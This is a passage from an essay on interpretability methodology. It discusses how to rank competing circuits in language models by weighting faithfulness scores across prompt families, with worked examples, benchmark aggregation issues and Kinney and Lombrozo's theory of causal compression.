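The next step would be to find the variable inside the network and change it there, leaving the prompt alone. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, did something similar for a different choice. They gave Llama-3.1 false statements such as "The capital of France is London", then asked for the capital of France. The model could answer from the statement or from what it had learned in training. They found a single direction in the activations of one layer that controls the choice. If h is the activation, u is a vector of length 1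 in that direction and c is a chosen number, they replaced h with

h − (u · h)u + cu

This sets the component along u to c and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The model should answer "London" when c is 6 and "Paris" when c is −6. A version of the model trained on the task got both answers right for 83 per cent of the questions, though the prompt no longer indicated which source to use. With written instructions instead, the figure was 95 per cent.

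Minder and colleagues selected the direction for having this effect, so its success on similar questions is not very surprising. The same direction also worked on other datasets and gave 73 per cent in the ordinary instruct model, without further training or examples, which is more impressive.

For names and letters, the researcher would look for a direction whose value differs between the two kinds of prompt. She would then set it to its usual value for letters while the model processes a prompt with names, and measure how faithfully each circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour under the same change. If the direction encodes the deciding variable, the letter circuit should now do better than the name circuit. Changing a random direction by the same amount should not have this effect. The model also has to keep answering "Mary", because the test can't show which circuit the model uses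 if the change ruins its answers.

She should make at least one prediction about a kind of label she didn't use to find the direction, such as "Person 1" and "Person 2". If the value for numbers is close to the value for letters, the letter circuit should also be the more faithful one for numbers. If that prediction fails, or if changing the direction doesn't affect which circuit does better, she has only found a way to sort the prompts she already had. Her joint account would still have a wider range than either circuit, but it would not be deeper.

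## Whether weighting schemes for circuits can be defended

A researcher may have to choose between two circuits without having found a variable that decides between them or a single mechanism behind both. The obvious method is to test both circuits on several prompt families, multiply each circuit's score on a family by that family's weight, and add up the results. A weighting scheme is a rule for setting the weights.

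Take an invented example. Two circuits of the same size, A and B, are candidates for indirect object identification. One family of prompts uses first names, another uses job titles such as "the nurse" and "the plumber", and another uses letters. With the same ablation throughout, the faithfulness scores are:

| Circuit | Names | Jobs | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

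All six scores are below 1, so a higher score means behaviour closer to the full model's. If the weights add up to 1, then

A's lead over B = 0.25 × names + 0.15 × jobs − 0.45 × letters

where each word stands for the weight of that family. Some weights put A ahead and others put B ahead, so a researcher who ranks the circuits this way has to defend her weights.

### Equal weights

With each of the three families weighted one third, A scores 0.700 and B scores 0.717. B's lead is less than a third of the median noise floor that Rai and colleagues found for a single family. An average over three families varies less than a score for one family, but a gap this small could easily be due to the choice of test prompts.

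The best defence of equal weights is that they stop a researcher from picking weights to suit her favourite circuit. They also seem fair when she knows of no reason to treat the families of prompts differently, which is the usual argument for giving every intervention the same probability. But someone has to divide the prompts into families first, and the result depends on how they are divided.

Suppose a colleague splits the name prompts into those that mention the giver first and those that mention the recipient first, and each circuit scores the same on both halves. Equal weights for the four families then give A and B scores of 0.763 and 0.713. The split puts A clearly ahead without adding any evidence about either circuit, because it raises the total weight of name prompts from a third to a half.

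Real collections of prompts are uneven in the same way. An equally weighted average over the families that Rai and colleagues built would give entity binding 53 per cent of the weight and addition 16 per cent. The eight entity-binding families that differ only in position would alone get a quarter. This unevenness doesn't affect the transfer results, which compare families in pairs, but it would affect any average over the collection.

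Weighting every prompt equally, instead of every family, doesn't solve the problem. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent whether something is alive, calculates faithfulness for each pair of original and corrupted prompts, averages over the pairs, and chooses the smallest circuit whose average reaches 85 per cent. A family's weight then depends on how many prompts someone wrote for it. A circuit could also reach 85 per cent by scoring 95 per cent on four fifths of the prompts and 45 per cent on the rest.

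Some researchers average the logit differences first and calculate faithfulness once, which introduces weights that are easy to miss. If each family has the same number of prompts, the pooled score is

Σ (dᵢ × fᵢ) / Σ dᵢ

where fᵢ is the circuit's faithfulness on family i and dᵢ is the gap there between the logit differences of the full model and the empty circuit. Say the gaps are 6 for names, 4 for jobs and 2 for letters. A then scores 0.808 and B scores 0.708, because names count three times as much as letters. The model's preference for the right answer is stronger on names, but that is no reason to think a circuit that works on names explains more.

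A more promising fix is to sort prompts by mechanism before weighting them. If the model handles both halves of the name prompts the same way, they would count as one family however anyone divided them. Rai and colleagues' clustering method is a step in this direction, though for now the weights would depend on how many groups the researcher chose.

### How benchmarks combine scores

The main benchmark for circuits is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025. It ranks methods of finding circuits, not individual circuits, but choosing an overall winner raises the same problem. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the benchmark works and reports on a contest that reused it, in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The tasks are indirect object identification,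 arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about object colours, and school science questions.

For each task and model, a method must supply nine circuits, ranging from 0.1 to 50 per cent of the network. The benchmark's software plots faithfulness against circuit size and calculates two numbers. The first is the area under the curve, which is larger when circuits outperform the full model. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which is smaller when circuits match the full model. Arad and colleagues suggest that the first may be more useful for finding circuits that make a model do well, and the second for explaining the whole algorithm the model uses.

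The second number also avoids an error that weighted averages can introduce. A circuit that scores 1.4 on one family and 0.6 on another averages 1, though it is faithful on neither. Averaging the distances from 1 gives 0.4, which is how far off the circuit is on each family.

Either area weights circuit sizes. On a linear scale, sizes from 20 to 50 per cent take up 60 per cent of the tested range. On a logarithmic scale, they take up 15 per cent, and sizes up to 5 per cent take up 63 per cent. A researcher who cares mostly about small circuits would therefore want the logarithmic scale.

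Arad and colleagues average the scores for addition and subtraction, but otherwise they don't combine scores across tasks or models. They report each of 11 combinations of task and model in its own column. They conclude that there is no clear winner and that the best method seems to depend on which of the two numbers one uses.

This restraint is sensible, because an overall average would depend on how one grouped the columns. For example, the simplest version of edge attribution patching has an average distance from the full model of 0.075 over the 11 columns, compared with 0.095 for a version that averages gradients over blends of internal activations, so the simple version looks better. But five of the columns come from Llama-3.1, and if we average within each of the four models first, both methods score 0.07. Pooling the test prompts would produce yet another weighting, in which the multiple-choice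 task would count for about 1 per cent, because it has only 50 of the more than 4,800 prompts in the private test set.

Missing results also make weighting schemes harder to defend. Several entries cover only three of the 11 columns. One team's method covers nine, with distances of at most 0.08 in eight of them and 0.45 in the other. Its average distance is 0.08, but it would have been 0.03 if the team had skipped that column. An average over the available results gives every missing result a weight of zero, and teams may be more likely to leave out the hard cases.

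### Frequency in use

A researcher could instead weight each family by how often people use prompts like it. If 60 per cent of the relevant prompts contain names, 30 per cent job titles and 10 per cent letters, A scores 0.855 and B scores 0.705.

This scheme is easy to interpret because the weighted score is the expected faithfulness on a prompt drawn at random from actual use. Splitting a family of prompts also leaves the totals unchanged. Dividing the name prompts in half, for example, gives each half a weight of 0.3. These are strong advantages for someone who wants to predict a model's behaviour over an ordinary day.

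But A could fail completely on letters and still score higher than B, by 0.825 to 0.705. The ranking can also change when users' habits do. If letters rose to 40 per cent of prompts, with names at 40 and jobs at 20, B would score higher, by 0.72 to 0.67. Nothing in the network would have changed, so it would be strange to say that B had become the deeper explanation. Haavelmo's throttle rule raised the same problem.

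The frequencies are also hard to find. Researchers build most test prompts from templates, so they would have to decide which real prompts count as similar to "Person X gives a drink to". Broad and narrow definitions of similarity could give very different weights.

### Stakes

Weighting by frequency leaves out how much a mistake matters. Suppose a law firm uses the model to read contracts, which often call the parties X and Y, and relies on a circuit to predict when the model will confuse them. The firm might multiply each family's frequency by the cost of a wrong prediction in that family. If a wrong prediction about letters costs ten times as much as any other, the weights are in the proportion 0.6 to 0.3 to 1.0, and B leads by 0.726 to 0.592.

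This is the best scheme so far for deciding which circuit to rely on, provided that the firm knows the costs and that they grow in proportion to the shortfall in faithfulness. They may not grow that way, since a circuit at 0.95 might lead to exactly the same decisions as one at 0.85, while a fall from 0.75 to 0.65 might make a circuit useless.

But how much each mistake matters is specific to the firm. A novelist who uses the same model to write dialogue might not care about letters at all, and would then rank A first. With the frequencies above, B ranks above A when a mistake about letters matters more than 4.3 times as much as any other mistake. Few people could confidently say whether their own ratio is above or below 4.3.

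### The worst case

Another option is to judge each circuit by its lowest score. A's is 0.30 and B's is 0.70, so B ranks higher. This gives all the weight to the family on which a circuit scores lowest, which may differ between circuits.

Judging an explanation by its worst case is reasonable when someone else chooses the prompts and wants the explanation to fail. An attacker who knows that A breaks down on letters will use letters, however rare they are in ordinary use. This method also needs no frequencies or estimates of how bad each failure would be, and splitting a family into identical halves can't change the lowest score.

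Ranking circuits by their lowest score does depend on which families are on the list. Suppose someone adds a family with badly misspelt names, on which A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.15. A is now ahead because of a family on which both circuits fail, and B's large advantage on letters no longer affects the ranking. Similarly, a circuit that scores 0.31 everywhere ranks above one that scores 0.99 on a hundred families and 0.30 on one more, although almost nobody would call the first circuit the deeper explanation.

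Noise makes this worse. The lowest of many scores tends to be one that chance has pushed down, and this effect grows with the number of families, so a circuit tested on 30 families will usually look worse than an equally good one tested on three.

### Sets of admissible weights

A researcher may be unable to justify exact weights but still be confident that some are unreasonable. She can keep every weighting she considers reasonable and rank one circuit above another only if it scores higher under all of them.

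For example, she might think that letters deserve at most 0.2 of the weight and have no view about how to divide the rest. There are infinitely many such weightings, but she only has to check the extreme ones. A's lead is a weighted sum, so its smallest value over the set occurs at one of the corners:

| Names | Jobs | Letters | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
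| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.03 |

A leads at every corner, so it leads under every admissible weighting. In fact, it leads whenever letters get a weight below 0.25. B leads whenever letters get more than about 0.36. In between, the result depends on how the remaining weight is divided between names and jobs.

This method ranks more pairs than one that requires a circuit to do at least as well on every family. Admitting every possible weighting would bring back that stricter requirement, just as accepting only the rankings on which all measures agree brings back the inclusion order. A single weighting would rank every pair or declare a tie, and a set of weightings usually falls between these two extremes. Suppose a circuit C scores 0.80, 0.80 and 0.60. If letters can get at most 0.2 of the weight, C leads B under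 every admissible weighting. But A leads C if all the weight goes to names, and C leads A if jobs get 0.8 and letters 0.2. The researcher can therefore discard B but can't rank A and C.

The dispute is then about which weights are admissible. A colleague who thinks letters deserve at least 0.4 will put B first with just as much confidence. Another might admit any weight for letters up to 0.3, which leaves A and B unranked. This is still progress, because colleagues can agree to put A first without agreeing on three exact numbers. They only need to agree that letters deserve less than a quarter of the weight.

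How they state the limit matters. "Letters get at most 0.2" means the same thing however anyone divides the name prompts, but the meaning of a limit on the ratio between families' weights depends on that division. With the original three families, B leads under every weighting in which no family gets more than 1.12 times the weight of another. After the colleague splits the name prompts, equal weights satisfy the same limit but put A ahead.

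Comolatti and Hoel take a similar approach to measures of causation. They argue that researchers don't have to agree on a single measure if a family of well-accepted measures supports the same conclusion. But finding some cases of causal emergence on every measure is weaker than finding that every measure ranks a given pair of causes the same way. They also show that the measures share a few ingredients, chiefly how sufficient and how necessary a cause is for its effect. This explains why the measures agree, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among a dozen independent measures would be. Likewise, if every admissible weighting comes from the same guess about how people use a model, agreement among the weightings supports a ranking only to the extent that the guess is right.

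### Depth or usefulness

One could object that even well-chosen weights, if they are taken from someone's purpose, measure how useful a circuit is to that person rather than how deep an explanation it provides. If the law firm's cost for a mistake about letters rises from four times the ordinary cost to five, B overtakes A on the stakes scheme. Yet the network, the prompts and the scores haven't changed, and each circuit can be used to answer the same what-if questions as before. If depth concerns what an outcome depends on, a change in the firm's costs shouldn't affect depth.

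The opposing view is that an explanation's depth always depends on the questions someone asks. We compare explanations by the what-if questions they answer, and no one counts every possible question. For example, a researcher who wants to know how GPT-2 small picks out a recipient has already chosen to ignore prompts about chemistry, and that choice is not a fact about the network.

Kinney and Lombrozo (2024), in *Building compressed causal models of the world*, offer a theory that supports this second view. They argue that how much detail a causal model should contain depends on what the lost detail is worth to the person who uses the model. In their example, someone who has to stock a pharmacy with headache medicines can describe each medicine by ingredient and type, or only by ingredient. The two types of Reptol help 98 per cent and 70 per cent of patients, and both types of Psylo help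 1 per cent.

Kinney and Lombrozo first measure the information that the shorter description loses:

information lost = I(detailed description; effect) − I(short description; effect)

Here I is what Griffiths and colleagues call specificity, in bits. If all four medicines are equally likely, the loss is about 0.06 bits. They then define the value of a description as the improvement it makes to the best decision one can expect to take, and calculate the loss of value in the same way:

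value lost = value(detailed description) − value(short description)

Suppose a correct decision about a medicine is worth 1 point and a mistake is worth 0. If the manager wants every medicine that helps at least half of patients, knowing the ingredient is enough to get every decision right, so no value is lost. If the manager requires 80 per cent, only one type of Reptol qualifies. Someone who knows only the ingredient then gets three medicines out of four right, so the loss of value is 0.25 points, even though the information lost is the same as before.

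They also consider an agent who wants only to predict the effect. She states a probability for each outcome, and her reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability she gave the actual outcome and that outcome's overall probability. The value lost then equals the information lost. A defender of the second view can conclude that a measure of information that seems neutral also has a purpose, namely accurate prediction.

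A defender of the first view can reply that knowing what would happen under each intervention is a special purpose, because a deep explanation is supposed to provide that knowledge, whereas stocking a pharmacy is a use of it. But even a researcher with no practical aims has to weight the interventions somehow, because the information lost depends on how likely each one is. If nine out of ten interventions with Reptol used the more effective type, the loss would be 0.03 bits instead of 0.06.

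The weights alone also do not determine the size of the loss. In an earlier conference paper, *Evaluations of Causal Claims Reflect a Trade-Off Between Informativeness and Compression*, Kinney and Lombrozo consider the same percentages for an imaginary mushroom, again with every intervention equally likely. They report a loss of 0.31 bits, five times as much, because their formula there compares the probabilities in the opposite direction.

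Kinney and Lombrozo tested the later theory on people. In one experiment, 372 participants made decisions like the pharmacist's and then rated causal claims. When the type of Reptol made no difference to the decision, participants rated "Reptol causes reductions in the severity of headaches" about as highly as the claim that specified the more effective type. When the type made a difference, they preferred the more specific claim. The researchers excluded 408 people for failing comprehension checks, but found similar patterns when they included everyone.

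This is good evidence that people's aims affect which causal claims they prefer. It is weaker evidence about depth, because the participants rated how good it would be to include each claim in a summary for a colleague, and someone who thinks depth and usefulness are different would expect the same ratings. Participants still cared about lost information in the experiments without a decision. When the short claim lost no information, 36 per cent strictly preferred it to the more detailed one, but only 10 per cent did when it lost 0.06 bits. Kinney and Lombrozo attribute this difference to the aim of predicting correctly, but the difference fits the first view at least as well.

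The theory also doesn't directly rank circuits A and B. Kinney and Lombrozo compare two descriptions only when one is a compression of the other, and they deliberately leave out a more general measure of compression. We could still calculate what each circuit is worth for a given decision, and since A and B are the same size, we might not need to compare how compressed they are. The law firm could use that calculation to choose a circuit, but the calculation wouldn't show that the firm's ranking is by depth.

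The two views are easier to reconcile if we separate the choice of question from the consequences of wrong answers. A researcher who asks only how the model handles first names can fairly give letters no weight, because her question excludes them. If she asks how it identifies indirect objects in general, letters are part of what she wants to explain, even if mistakes about them have minor consequences. So weights that follow from the question can bear on depth, while weights that follow from the consequences of mistakes measure usefulness. But a general question about indirect objects doesn't determine whether letters should get a tenth of the weight or a third. Unless the researcher can find a further reason to choose, she should allow both weights, and then A and B are unranked.

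### What to report

A researcher who ranks circuits with weights should publish the full table of scores, so that readers with other purposes can apply their own weights. The table should also specify the test, including the replacement values, the token positions and whether the researcher ablated nodes, edges or paths. Miller and colleagues list three further choices that define an ablation: how finely the researcher divides the network, whether she removes the original signal or restores it, and whether she does this to the circuit or to the rest of the network.

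Geng and colleagues set a good example by reporting the rate of misranked pairs separately for each of 14 tasks and three interventions. When the intervention uses zeros, the rates for their ten tasks with known mechanisms average 34 per cent but range from 8 to 70 per cent. The average alone would mislead a researcher working on almost any of those tasks.

They also compared circuits of equal size that existing search methods had found for four tasks in ordinary language models. Even with resampling, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score reproduced the model's answers less well in 13 to 24 per cent of pairs, depending on the search method. If the scores for individual families are wrong in this way, weights can't correct them, and a weighted average can be wrong too.

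The researcher should state her weights and the reason for them, preferably before she sees the scores. She should also report the weights at which the ranking reverses. For circuits A and B, if names get twice as much weight as jobs, the ranking reverses when the weight on letters reaches 32.5 per cent. A reader who thinks letters deserve about 10 per cent can accept that A is ahead without worrying about the exact figure, but at about a third the two circuits are nearly tied.

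The same calculation is possible for the two real circuits that Rai and colleagues found on names and letters in GPT-2 small. When each edge is ablated directly, equal weights leave the circuits almost tied, at 0.780 for the name circuit and 0.775 for the letter circuit. The name circuit leads as long as names get more than 49 per cent of the weight. With the faster search, it leads only if names get more than 67.5 per cent. A researcher who gives names 60 per cent would therefore rank the name circuit first with direct ablation and second with the faster search.
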